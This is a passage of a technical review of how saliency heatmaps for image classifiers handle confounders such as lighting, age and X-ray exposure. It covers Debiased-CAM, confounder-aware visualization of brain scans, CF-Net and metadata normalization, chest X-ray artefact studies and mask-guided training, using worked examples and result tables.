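The choice of photographs also favoured the method. Zhang and colleagues selected ten whose clean heatmaps were good, whose ordinary heatmaps were visibly wrong under strong blur, and whose Debiased-CAM heatmaps were between the two in quality. This selection is suitable for testing whether people notice the difference, but it can't show how often they would benefit. Every heatmap also explained the correct label, even where the network would have predicted another, so a convincing heatmap could only push people towards the right answer. In practice, a user also needs to notice when the classifier is wrong, and a convincing heatmap for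 a wrong label could make that harder.

### Is the clean heatmap the right target?

Zhang and colleagues assume that the clean picture's heatmap is correct, and they advise having people check this. If the ordinary network relies on a copyright watermark, its heatmap of the clean picture will mark the watermark, and the new network will learn to mark it too.

Even when the heatmap of a clean photograph is correct, it can be the wrong training target for a distorted version. Suppose a black dog's head appears as a uniform black patch at night. Nothing in the patch distinguishes a dog from a cat, so a good classifier has to use the outline of the body or the lead in someone's hand. But the daylight heatmap marks the head, and training rewards the network for marking it in the dark as well. Similarly, when a fish is only a grey smudge, the pose of the man holding it is real evidence that the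 object is a fish.

The target is most doubtful when the label describes the light, as "sunny" and "dawn or dusk" do in the outdoor experiment, because changing a photograph from day to night also changes the evidence for the label.

The authors' main defence is that Debiased-CAM retrains the classifier along with its heatmap. The Grad-CAM layers are frozen, so the heatmap can only move if the feature maps or their slopes change, and these also produce the prediction. The argument is strongest for a network that averages each feature map Aₖ over its N positions and then adds up the averages with weights wₖ. Every position of map k then has the slope wₖ/N, so Grad-CAM gives a position the value

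Σₖ wₖAₖ / N

before it discards negative values. Added up over all positions, these values equal the class score, apart from a constant. In such a network, a heatmap that marks the fish means that the units at the fish's position in the last layer really do supply the score. The network of Zhang and colleagues has additional layers after the averaging, so the equality may hold only roughly.

But frozen layers don't guarantee that the heatmap shows which parts of the picture the network used. Each unit in the last layer responds to a large part of the picture, so a unit at the fish's position can also respond to the man's arms. The heatmap loss rewards strong evidence at the fish's position, wherever in the picture that evidence came from. A network could therefore satisfy the loss by carrying information about the man across to that position. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that someone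 could retrain an unfair model's explanations to make it look fair.

Other training methods avoid the problem of choosing a target for the heatmaps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* studies adversarial training, which uses pictures slightly altered to mislead the network. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes, and its heatmaps become sparser and steadier under noise. However, it can worsen stability on a measure that takes the network's output into account. The paper also adds a smoothing step inside the network, which makes the heatmaps more coherent.

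An experiment could settle whether Debiased-CAM hides a change in what the classifier uses. One could replace the fish in the sharp photograph with another object of the same size, blur the result exactly as before, and record how far the retrained network's score for "fish" falls. One would then do the same with the man replaced instead. Blurring after the replacement avoids a sharp edge that could disturb the network. Similarity to the clean heatmap and people's ratings can't settle the question, because neither measures how the network responds when the pixels change.

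If the heatmap gives the fish 80% of the importance, replacing the fish should lower the score far more than replacing the man. The two effects needn't add up exactly, since the network may combine evidence from both, and strong blur also mixes light across the border between them. But if replacing the man lowered the score more on most pictures, the heatmap would reflect the sharp photograph and mislead the user about the blurred one. Running the test on the ordinary and fine-tuned networks too would show whether Debiased-CAM had made the classifier rely on the fish again or had only changed its heatmap.

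## Removing a measured confounder from the heatmaps of brain scans

*Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets* (Zhao, Adeli and colleagues, 2019) changes only the heatmap and leaves the trained classifier as it is, whereas Debiased-CAM repairs heatmaps by retraining the classifier. In the brain scans it studies, the confounder is usually a fact about the person, such as age. The procedure needs only one number per image, the confounder's value, so it could also use a measured image condition such as brightness.

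Suppose the patients in a study are older on average than the healthy volunteers. The ventricles, fluid-filled cavities inside the brain, grow with age, so a classifier can use large ventricles as a clue to the disease. If it does, its heatmap will mark them. The heatmap correctly shows what the classifier uses, but a neuroscientist who reads it as a map of the disease may mistake normal ageing for damage.

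### The feature test and partial back-propagation

The method treats the network as two parts. The convolutional layers turn a scan into a list of numbers, called features, and the fully connected layers turn the features into a score s between 0 and 1 for "patient". The ordinary heatmap shows the absolute value of the gradient of s with respect to each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel).

To find the confounded features, Zhao and colleagues take the value of each feature fⱼ in all the training scans and fit the regression

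fⱼ = β₀ + β₁s + β₂z

where z is the confounder, here age. The term with s is needed because a feature that responds only to the disease will also be higher in older people, simply because more of them are patients. β₂ measures the association with age that remains among scans with the same score. If a t-test rejects β₂ = 0 at p < 0.05, the feature counts as confounded. With several confounders, each gets its own term, and one significant term is enough.

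The next step removes those features from the gradient. By the chain rule, the slope of the score at voxel v is a sum over the features, and the method multiplies each term by bⱼ, which is 0 for a confounded feature and 1 for any other:

cleaned slope at voxel v = Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂s/∂fⱼ × ∂fⱼ/∂xᵥ

Zhao and colleagues call this partial back-propagation. They insert a layer that holds the confounded features at their values for a given scan, which leaves the scan's score unchanged, and then compute the gradient as usual.

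### A test with a known answer

They first tried the method on artificial 32 by 32 pixel pictures, each with four blurry spots, one in each quarter. The standard deviation that sets a spot's width was a random number between 2 and 6 in one group of 512 pictures and between 4 and 8 in the other. A small network with 32 features learned to separate the groups, and its average heatmap marked all four spots.

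Zhao and colleagues then declared the widths of two diagonally opposite spots to be confounders. The test flagged every feature that came from those spots, and the cleaned map marked only the other two spots. It also flagged several features that it should have kept. The researchers accept these errors in exchange for a sensitive test and note that the p-value threshold controls the trade-off.

The task was easy in one respect because the spots were in separate quarters, so a feature could depend on one without depending on another. Age and disease, by contrast, can change the same brain tissue.

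### HIV and puberty

The two experiments on real scans had no known answer:

| | HIV study | Adolescent study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 223 healthy, 122 with HIV | 334 boys, 340 girls |
| Classifier predicts | HIV infection | Sex |
| Confounder | Age (average 45 in healthy people, 51 in patients) | Pubertal development score (average 2.86 in boys, 3.41 in girls) |
| Accuracy | 73% | 89.5% |
| Where cleaning weakened the heatmap | Around the posterior ventricles | Frontal and inferior parietal regions, caudate |

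In the HIV study, the test flagged 804 of 4,096 features. Up to about 170 of these could have no link to age, because a 5% threshold also flags about one in twenty such features. The weaker importance around the ventricles fits what is known about ageing. But the paper notes that HIV is often suspected of speeding up brain ageing, so enlarged ventricles could be partly an effect of the infection. The cleaned map can't show how much of the removed importance was due to the disease.

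In the adolescent study, the cleaned map placed the sex difference mainly in the temporal lobe, consistent with earlier research. The result for the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, is less clear. Earlier studies often found it proportionately larger in females at various ages, yet its importance fell after cleaning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that puberty contributes to the sex difference in the caudate. The test may also have removed features that contained information about both sex and puberty.

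Cleaning also can't repair errors in the original heatmap. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested several attribution methods on about 45,000 brain scans. Among other tasks, they trained networks to predict quantities that can be predicted from only one brain region, and confirmed that predictions became almost worthless when they removed that region. Grad-CAM often missed the region and LRP marked unrelated ones, while SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. The ranking was reversed on ImageNet photographs. Partial back-propagation should also work with SmoothGrad, since the extra layer only changes which features the gradient can pass through.

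### An illustration with brightness

To see what the procedure would do with an image condition, take an invented classifier of dogs and cats whose training photographs of dogs are mostly brighter. It has three features. One tracks the muzzle, one tracks the picture's mean brightness, and one is the sum of the two. Suppose the classifier fits its training pictures so well that it scores every dog 1 and every cat 0:

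| Picture | Score s | Brightness z | Muzzle feature | Brightness feature | Mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, bright | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Dog, dim | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Cat, bright | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cat, dim | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The muzzle feature equals s, so β₂ is 0 and the method keeps it, even though bright pictures have higher muzzle values on average. The brightness feature equals z and the mixed feature equals s + z, so β₂ is 1 for both and the method drops them.

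Now suppose that the score responds to the muzzle, brightness and mixed features in the proportion 5 : 2 : 3. A pixel on the muzzle moves the muzzle feature by 4 units and the brightness feature by 1, and so the mixed feature by 5. A pixel in the sky moves the brightness and mixed features by 1 each:

| Pixel | Ordinary heatmap | Cleaned heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 5×4 + 2×1 + 3×5 = 37 | 5×4 = 20 |
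| Sky | 2×1 + 3×1 = 5 | 0 |

The sky goes dark, as intended, but the muzzle also loses importance it should have kept. Of its original 37 units, 32 came from the muzzle's shape (20 through the muzzle feature and 12 through the mixed one), and the cleaned map shows only 20 of those 32.

Mean brightness is easy to measure, but it depends on the subject as well as the lighting. A white dog makes a picture brighter than a black dog does in the same light, so the test could drop a feature that tracks fur colour. The camera's recorded exposure settings might help separate the effect of the light from that of the fur. A shadow would be harder to measure, because one number doesn't describe where it falls.

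### Where the feature test fails

A feature that passes the test can still help reveal the confounder when combined with others. Suppose 100 features each contain age plus independent noise whose standard deviation is ten times that of age. Each feature has a correlation of only 0.1 with age, and in a study of 345 people roughly half of them would pass. The average of those that passed would have a correlation of about 0.6 with age, because averaging cancels much of the noise.

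Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained an ordinary network on the same 345 HIV scans and then predicted the ages of healthy people from all its features together. The predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ages, so the full set of features contained a lot of information about age. Neither paper reports the same check on only the features that passed the 2019 test, which would show whether that test had missed much.

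Testing features one at a time can also remove too much. The two-paint classifier from earlier subtracts the logarithm of the background pixel from that of the painted object. If those logarithms are the features, the method drops both because each varies with the light. The cleaned map is then blank, even though the light cancels out in the subtraction and doesn't affect the score.

Another weakness is that the regression uses the classifier's score where one would expect the true diagnosis. Suppose the dog classifier's score is half the mixed feature, so it is 0.85 for a bright dog and 0.65 for a dim one. The mixed feature is then 2s, so β₂ is 0 and the test doesn't flag it. The cleaned map is identical to the original, although brightness directly changes the score. The test does flag the muzzle feature, which equals 2s − z, even though that feature has nothing to do with brightness. Something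 similar may explain some of the wrongly flagged features in the experiment with the four spots. The problem is smaller if the scores are close to the true labels, as they often are on training data, but the paper doesn't report how close they were.

The regression also detects only linear relationships, so a feature that responds equally to very dark and very bright pictures can have a β₂ of zero and pass.

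### What the cleaned map leaves out

Even if the test sorted every feature correctly, the classifier would still use the confounded ones. In a subset of the 2020 paper's scans where patients and healthy people had similar ages, the ordinary network recognised 66% of the older HIV patients but only 36% of the younger ones. When such a network labels a young patient healthy, the label may be partly due to age. The ordinary heatmap could hint at this by marking the ventricles, but cleaning it would remove the hint.

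As with suppressors, whether the omission is a fault depends on the purpose. It suits a neuroscientist studying HIV, but not a doctor checking a prediction or a developer looking for shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues also plotted the difference between the original and cleaned maps, and a developer may find that plot the most useful of the three.

### Removing the confounder from the classifier

Most later work changes the classifier itself, so that an ordinary gradient map can describe everything the classifier does without including the confounder. This idea predates the 2019 method, since *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed filtering out the network weights associated with a confounder.

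The 2020 paper's method, CF-Net, deals with information spread over many features. It adds a component that predicts the confounder from all the features together, while the convolutional layers learn to make that prediction fail. In the HIV study, this component was trained only on healthy people, so it learned normal ageing rather than ageing caused by HIV. With CF-Net, the correlation between predicted and true age fell from 0.95 to 0.12. On the age-matched scans, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 74.2%, and the share of younger patients recognised rose from 36% to 63%.

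CF-Net's HIV heatmap left out the ventricles, as did the cleaned map from 2019, though both maps come from the same scans and largely the same researchers. The two methods disagreed about sex differences. The cleaned map highlighted mainly the temporal lobe, while CF-Net's highlighted only structures beneath the cortex. Each map may accurately show what its own network uses, but then neither can serve as a general map of how boys' and girls' brains differ.

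For mixed features, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, subtract the confounder's share instead of dropping the feature. Their regression also uses the true label in place of the score:

fⱼ = β₀ + β₁y + β₂z + rest

new feature = fⱼ − β₂z

In the dog example, this correction turns the mixed feature back into the muzzle feature. The method was tested on another set of pictures with four spots, where a classifier that ignored the confounder could reach at most 83.3% accuracy. An ordinary network reached 94.1%, so it must have used the confounder. The corrected network reached 83.4%.

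That result needed batches of 2,000 pictures. Networks train on small batches, but the regression is unreliable when a batch is too small. With 200 pictures per batch, the corrected network still scored 89.5%. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (Vento, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the batch calculation with a penalty during training. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) updates the regression with each new example, which also makes it usable in vision transformers.

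Shah and colleagues compared these versions on 10,686 scans of children, again predicting sex with puberty as the confounder. They measured the squared distance correlation between features and confounder, which takes all the features together and is zero only if they are independent of it:

| Network | Accuracy | Dependence on puberty, boys | Dependence on puberty, girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
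| Lu and colleagues' version | 87.6% | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| Vento and colleagues' version | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Shah and colleagues' version | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

With batches of 128 scans, the features depended more on puberty after correction with the 2021 method than with no correction. Earlier work had found that the cerebellum was the region most confounded by puberty, and with the recursive version it was no longer among the ten most important regions.

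Subtraction can even add information about the confounder. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and the regression subtracts 0.1 times the brightness. A value of 0.93 can then only come from a picture with a brightness of 0.7, and a non-linear classifier can learn to recover the brightness from the feature. *Confound-leakage* warns that standard confounder removal can cause such problems when a non-linear model follows it. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that predictions got slightly better after removing sex, age and education, instead of worse as expected, and suggests that such leakage may be the reason.

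*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) instead limits the damage to mixed features by suppressing an unwanted feature only under set conditions, such as when an attribution method shows that the feature affected the prediction for that image. For other images, the model keeps the useful information that suppression would have distorted.

In *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use separate sets of features for the disease, the recorded confounders and individual variation, and compute the heatmap from the disease output alone. Their training objective doesn't directly penalise age information in the disease features, but in their tests each recorded confounder was strongly correlated only with the features meant for it. For people with mild cognitive impairment, the heatmap still marked a lateral ventricle, which is plausible because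 the disease, like ageing, enlarges the ventricles.

All of these methods require knowing the confounder. The 2026 framework cannot find one that nobody recorded. According to the CF-Net paper, if every patient is older than every healthy person, no method can be guaranteed to separate age from disease using the data alone. Experimenters can often measure or vary lighting, but Shah and colleagues still list it among the confounders for future work.

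## Chest X-rays with artificial confounders

A dog classifier doesn't need information about lighting, but an X-ray classifier often needs intensity because it can be a sign of disease. Fluid in a lung absorbs more of the beam than air does, so less radiation reaches the detector and the area looks whiter. Beam strength and signal processing also affect how white it looks. Suppose healthy lung lets through 40% of the beam and fluid-filled lung 20%. At half the exposure, as much radiation reaches the detector through healthy lung as through fluid-filled lung at full exposure.

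X-ray systems commonly take the logarithm of the signal, which turns a change in exposure into a constant added to every pixel. A shift of this kind changed the heatmaps of the twin networks without changing their output.

Equipment, procedures and patients all differ between hospitals, which makes the equipment a likely confounder. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used X-rays from three sources. The beam entered from the front of the body in 38% of the test X-rays from the American NIH Clinical Center, but in none of those from two hospitals in Hanoi. The researchers' software also had to invert any Hanoi files that stored white as the lowest value, the same reversal that changed the watermark's importance in some heatmaps.

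### When intensity is the evidence

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, designed a task that a network can solve only by reading intensity. Each picture shows a grey circle on a black background, with 50 to 70 small squares of random greys as noise. The circle's grey value determines which of three classes the picture is in. The classes alternate along the scale, with values of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240 all in the same class. A network therefore cannot separate the classes just by judging whether the circle is darker or lighter.

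They trained a larger and a smaller convolutional network on 250,000 pictures, and repeated the training on pictures with shuffled pixels, which have no shapes:

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| Smaller | 91.7% | 84.5% |

The baseline accuracy was 35.3%. The smaller network did better with shapes, but the larger one did almost as well without them. Even the smallest circle covers about 800 pixels, while a noise square covers at most 81, so the frequency of the circle's grey value is enough to distinguish it.

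Guided Backprop tends to mark edges whether or not they matter, so Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy modified it. Their version measures how the output changes when a small pattern is added to a patch of the picture, rather than when one pixel changes. The patterns come from principal component analysis, which finds the main ways patches differ. In many test pictures, the new heatmap marked the inside of the circle.

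They take this as confirmation that the network uses intensity. That already follows from the accuracies, since nothing else in the picture predicts the class. It is less certain that the network gets the intensity from the inside of the circle. On a black background, the step in brightness at the circle's border equals the circle's grey value, so the network could use the border instead, and a heatmap that marks the border could be accurate.

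### Three artefacts in X-rays of the heart

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested whether explanations can reveal an artefact that a classifier has learned to use. They took chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and trained classifiers to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They added one of three artefacts to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and left all the others unchanged:

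| Artefact | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| A tag in the lower left corner | A hospital's label |
| Bright vertical lines | Foreign material in the equipment's light path |
| A slanted obstruction across the lower part | An artefact in many CheXpert pictures |

The artefact never appears with a normal heart, so even at 20% its presence always identifies an abnormal one. A higher percentage makes the artefact more common and its absence more informative. Ranking the X-rays by the artefact alone would give an AUROC of 0.60 at 20%, 0.75 at 50%, 0.90 at 80% and 1 at 100%.

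The test X-rays contained the artefact as often as the training X-rays, so a high AUROC could not establish whether a classifier relied on the heart. But the AUROC rose steadily with the percentage for all three artefacts and almost reached 1 at 100%, which indicates that the classifiers were using them. To check individual X-rays, Sun and colleagues evaluated explanations only where adding or removing the artefact reversed the prediction.

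They compared six methods. They used five to explain a ResNet50: Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, LIME, a version of SHAP that hides whole regions, and Gifsplanation, which gradually alters the X-ray to change the prediction and displays the differences. The sixth, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier that generates a map for each disease and then computes the prediction from that map with logistic regression.

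Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact that the heatmap ranks highly:

confounder sensitivity = artefact pixels in the heatmap's top 10% / all artefact pixels

If a tag has 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top tenth, the score is 0.8. A random heatmap would score about 0.1. The measure suits small artefacts better than large ones, because an obstruction that covers a fifth of the picture can't score above 0.5. The second measure is the correlation between the heatmaps for the image with and without the artefact, which should be low if the classifier relies on the artefact.

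SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both measures. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that a small tag can fit inside one of the regions that SHAP hides. A thin line down the chest probably shares its regions with lung and heart, so hiding the line also hides anatomy. In the paper's examples, only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way a person could interpret.

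SHAP tended to mark only the artefact, while Attri-Net also marked features of the heart. Sun and colleagues point out that the two classifiers may have made their decisions differently, in which case both explanations could be right. Attri-Net's prediction depends on its map by construction, but a neural network generates that map from the whole X-ray, so a bright spot on the heart could still contain information from elsewhere, as with Debiased-CAM.

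Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the artefact was in the classifier's training data. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure because they expect a score of 0 for classifiers trained without artefacts. But if they applied their selection rule to these classifiers too, they kept only X-rays in which the artefact reversed the prediction. The artefact must have affected the classifier's processing of those X-rays, so a faithful heatmap should mark it. Some results for 100% are missing because no prediction was reversed, which is surprising for classifiers that could rely entirely on the artefact.

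### False alarms and blurred backgrounds

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for detecting a classifier's reliance on artefacts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2018 sanity checks, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and name dog breeds. Their artefacts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each tied to one class.

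They used a "spurious score" to confirm that a classifier relied on an artefact. They took images that lacked the artefact and that the classifier assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and measured how many predictions switched to the class it was tied to. They considered a classifier reliant if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and every class.

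They then gave both kinds of classifier pictures with the tag and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The comparison used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for bone age:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
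| Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also marked it substantially when the classifier did not. On the dog pictures, the gradient heatmap resembled the tag-only map more for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). This agrees with the watermark experiment, but disturbed processing is a less likely explanation here because the tag rarely changed the normal classifier's prediction. The tag could still have changed the scores without changing the predicted label.

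A classifier's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect. All four methods indicated it poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A viewer can recognise a tag under a bright patch, but a bright patch on the background doesn't show that the classifier was responding to the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating for a reliant classifier was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible artefacts. Without explanations, the median was 4. The only group that clearly rejected the reliant classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag".

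The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found gradient-based methods unreliable, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net. Sun and colleagues knew where each artefact was and measured whether the heatmap marked it, but did not test whether someone without that knowledge would notice the artefact. Some clues may be invisible to any viewer. Achara, Puyol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can predict a patient's sex from medical images even when people can't see the relevant features.

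### Heatmaps that lie on the anatomy

Developers often check whether a heatmap lies on the relevant organ. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven attribution methods to chest X-rays with confirmed findings and concluded from the maps that its predictions are based on relevant anatomy instead of confounders in the dataset. That conclusion doesn't follow if a confounder overlaps that anatomy. Sun and colleagues' bright lines can cross the heart, and a difference in exposure affects every pixel of the heart.

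Chapagai and colleagues tested a related assumption, that well-placed heatmaps accompany correct predictions. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then evaluated both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. For each heatmap, they divided the share of importance that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a uniform heatmap scores 1.

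DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM heatmaps had medians between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for correct and false alarms alike. The researchers give a simple reason. A confident false alarm also comes from strong apparent evidence for a disease, and that evidence is usually in the chest. They then kept only half of the alarms, choosing them either by the placement of the heatmap or by the network's confidence:

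| Alarms kept | False alarms, NIH | False alarms, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| Half with the best-placed heatmaps | 64.8% | 50.3% |
| Half with the highest confidence | not given here | 42.1% |

Keeping only the more confident half of the predictions cut false alarms by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. Adding heatmap placement to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011. DenseNet-121's predictions with well-placed heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH and more often right in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi. Much of this reversal is probably due to differences in which diseases the network reported at each hospital. The NIH labels, which software extracted from written reports, also contain errors.

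### Training heatmaps to stay inside a mask

Even if a well-placed heatmap is weak evidence about a finished classifier, a developer might hope to improve the classifier by constraining its heatmaps to the anatomy. *CLARiTy* (2025) constrains its chest X-ray heatmaps with broad anatomical masks that cover 26% of the image on average. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested whether such constraints stop a classifier from relying on a confounder, and initially expected that they would.

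They compared ordinary training with five alternatives that use a mask of the relevant area:

| Method | What it does during training |
|---|---|
| Masked | Shows the network only pictures with shuffled pixels outside the mask |
| ActDiff | Penalises differences between the network's features for the full picture and for the shuffled one |
| Adversarial | Trains a second network to tell those features apart, and the classifier to prevent it |
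| GradMask | Penalises slopes outside the mask |
| Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) | Penalises squared slopes of the log-probabilities outside the mask |

Only the last two act on the heatmap itself. GradMask, for example, minimises

L = L_label + λ × ‖slopes of |y₀ − y₁| outside the mask‖

where y₀ and y₁ are the two class scores and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If two pixels outside the mask have slopes of 3 and 4 and the rest have none, the penalty is 5λ. A slope penalty has the same blind spot as a gradient heatmap, so a pixel can escape it where the score has levelled off.

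The first task used artificial pictures with one or two crosses. In the training pictures, a box appeared in one bottom corner if there was one cross and in the other if there were two. In the test pictures, the corners were swapped. The ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got an AUROC of 0, so it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross pictures in the wrong order. All five alternatives reduced this reliance, and trained networks with better-placed heatmaps tended to get better test results. The Masked network was an exception because it classified well although its heatmaps still marked the box, which was never intact in its training pictures.

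The other two tasks used real X-rays. In the site task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart came from the Spanish collection PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and the test set reversed these shares. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture. In the view task, the network had to recognise pneumonia. In training, 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia had the same beam direction, and the test set again reversed the shares. The masks were boxes that doctors had drawn around the pneumonia.

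To score a heatmap, Viviano and colleagues selected as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contained and divided the overlap of the two areas by their union. These are the averages over ten training runs, using Integrated Gradients:

| Training | Site: AUROC | Site: overlap | View: AUROC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
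| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no confounder in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

ActDiff's classification performance did not track its heatmap overlap in either task. In the view task, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between its heatmaps and the mask fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The overlap for occlusion heatmaps also fell, from 0.08 to 0.04. In the site task, its heatmaps overlapped the mask more than those of the network trained without a confounder, but its AUROC was 0.73 compared with 0.93, so a developer choosing between the two networks by their heatmaps would pick the worse classifier.

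Viviano and colleagues come to doubt that heatmaps are useful for diagnosing whether a network has learned the wrong features. One reason they give is that a confounder can lie inside the mask. For example, X-rays from two hospitals may differ in exposure or contrast over the whole chest, and a circular mask around the chest does not remove that difference. Another reason is that a filter learned from tissue inside the mask can also respond to something similar outside it.

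The results are weaker evidence about whether the penalties themselves work. The search for settings gave RRR a weight of 0.0001 in both confounded X-ray tasks, the lowest value allowed, so its penalty probably had almost no effect. When the researchers allowed smaller weights for ActDiff in the view task, the search gave a λ of about 10⁻¹², and the AUROC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that even tiny weights make the penalty strong when the masks are small. The gain seems more likely to have had another cause, such as the much lower learning rate or the shuffled pictures passing through the network. The mismatch between heatmaps and test results remains either way.

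The validation data also helped, because Viviano and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point using X-rays with the same reversed correlation as the test set. When they gave the validation set the training set's correlation and fixed λ at 1, the ordinary network scored 0.96 on the validation set in the site task but 0.64 on the test set, where masked training still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74. In the view task, no method scored above 0.43. Someone who doesn't suspect a confounder will usually have validation data with the same correlation as the training set. The researchers advise collecting validation data from a different setting, which doesn't require knowing what the confounder is.

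### Patches, scenery and colour casts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, returned to the question with artificial pictures in which they knew exactly what belonged to the object. They placed clothing from Fashion MNIST on small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the clothing's class in 50, 80 or 95% of the training pictures. They trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer with four kinds of guidance:

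| Guidance | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Also trains on the object alone, against a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Trains the network to be undecided when the object is missing |
| Invariance | Penalises gradient importance outside the object |
| Alignment | Rewards a gradient heatmap that resembles the object's mask |

The researchers tested each network on the object alone and on the shortcut alone to measure its reliance on each without a heatmap. In networks trained without guidance, a stronger shortcut raised accuracy on images where the shortcut correlated with the label as in training, and lowered it on images with random shortcuts, as intended.

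The two methods that change the training pictures, Sufficiency and Uncertainty, raised accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and nearly all of the clear gains came from Sufficiency. The two methods that constrain the heatmap raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but they increased the share of importance on the object by up to 14 points. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ using the same random-shortcut test set.

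Dembinsky and colleagues also checked the heatmaps with a form of pixel flipping. With the 95% patch, a combination of all four methods improved ResNet18's accuracy, its reliance on the object and the placement of its heatmaps, but the heatmaps did worse at pixel flipping. They suggest that guidance shifted the heatmaps towards the object more than it shifted the network's actual reliance. The test doesn't prove this, because replacing pixels can itself disturb a network, but the explanation fits the small gains in accuracy.

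In both studies, a better-placed heatmap didn't imply a better classifier, and the newer one rules out inaccurate masks as the only reason. Guidance helped mainly when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Changing the training images looks more promising than penalising the heatmap in both studies, but the evidence is less clear in the older one, where GradMask did almost as well as Masked training in the site task, and Masked training reduced the AUROC to 0.50 in the view task when there was no confounder to remove.

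The colour cast was the hardest shortcut to correct. Cutting out the object removes the corner patch and the background, but the object keeps its tint, so a network trained with Sufficiency still learns to predict the class from the tint. Exposure causes the same problem in chest X-rays. If one hospital's X-rays are whiter and its patients are sicker, training on the lungs alone doesn't remove the difference in whiteness. The heatmap can then lie entirely on the lungs even though the classifier is using their whiteness to identify the hospital.

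## Changing one image property at a time and measuring the prediction

The whiteness of a whole X-ray has no location, so a heatmap can't point to it. Take a classifier whose score is simply the mean of a picture's 10,000 pixel values. Every pixel has a slope of 1/10,000, so the gradient heatmap is a single flat tone, although adding 0.2 to every pixel raises the score by 0.2. If the score is instead the picture's contrast, measured by the standard deviation of its pixel values, the slope at pixel i is

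(xᵢ − mean) / (10,000 × standard deviation)

Taking absolute values makes this heatmap bright on the lightest and darkest pixels, regardless of what they depict. A viewer might conclude that the classifier responds to white fur and black noses.

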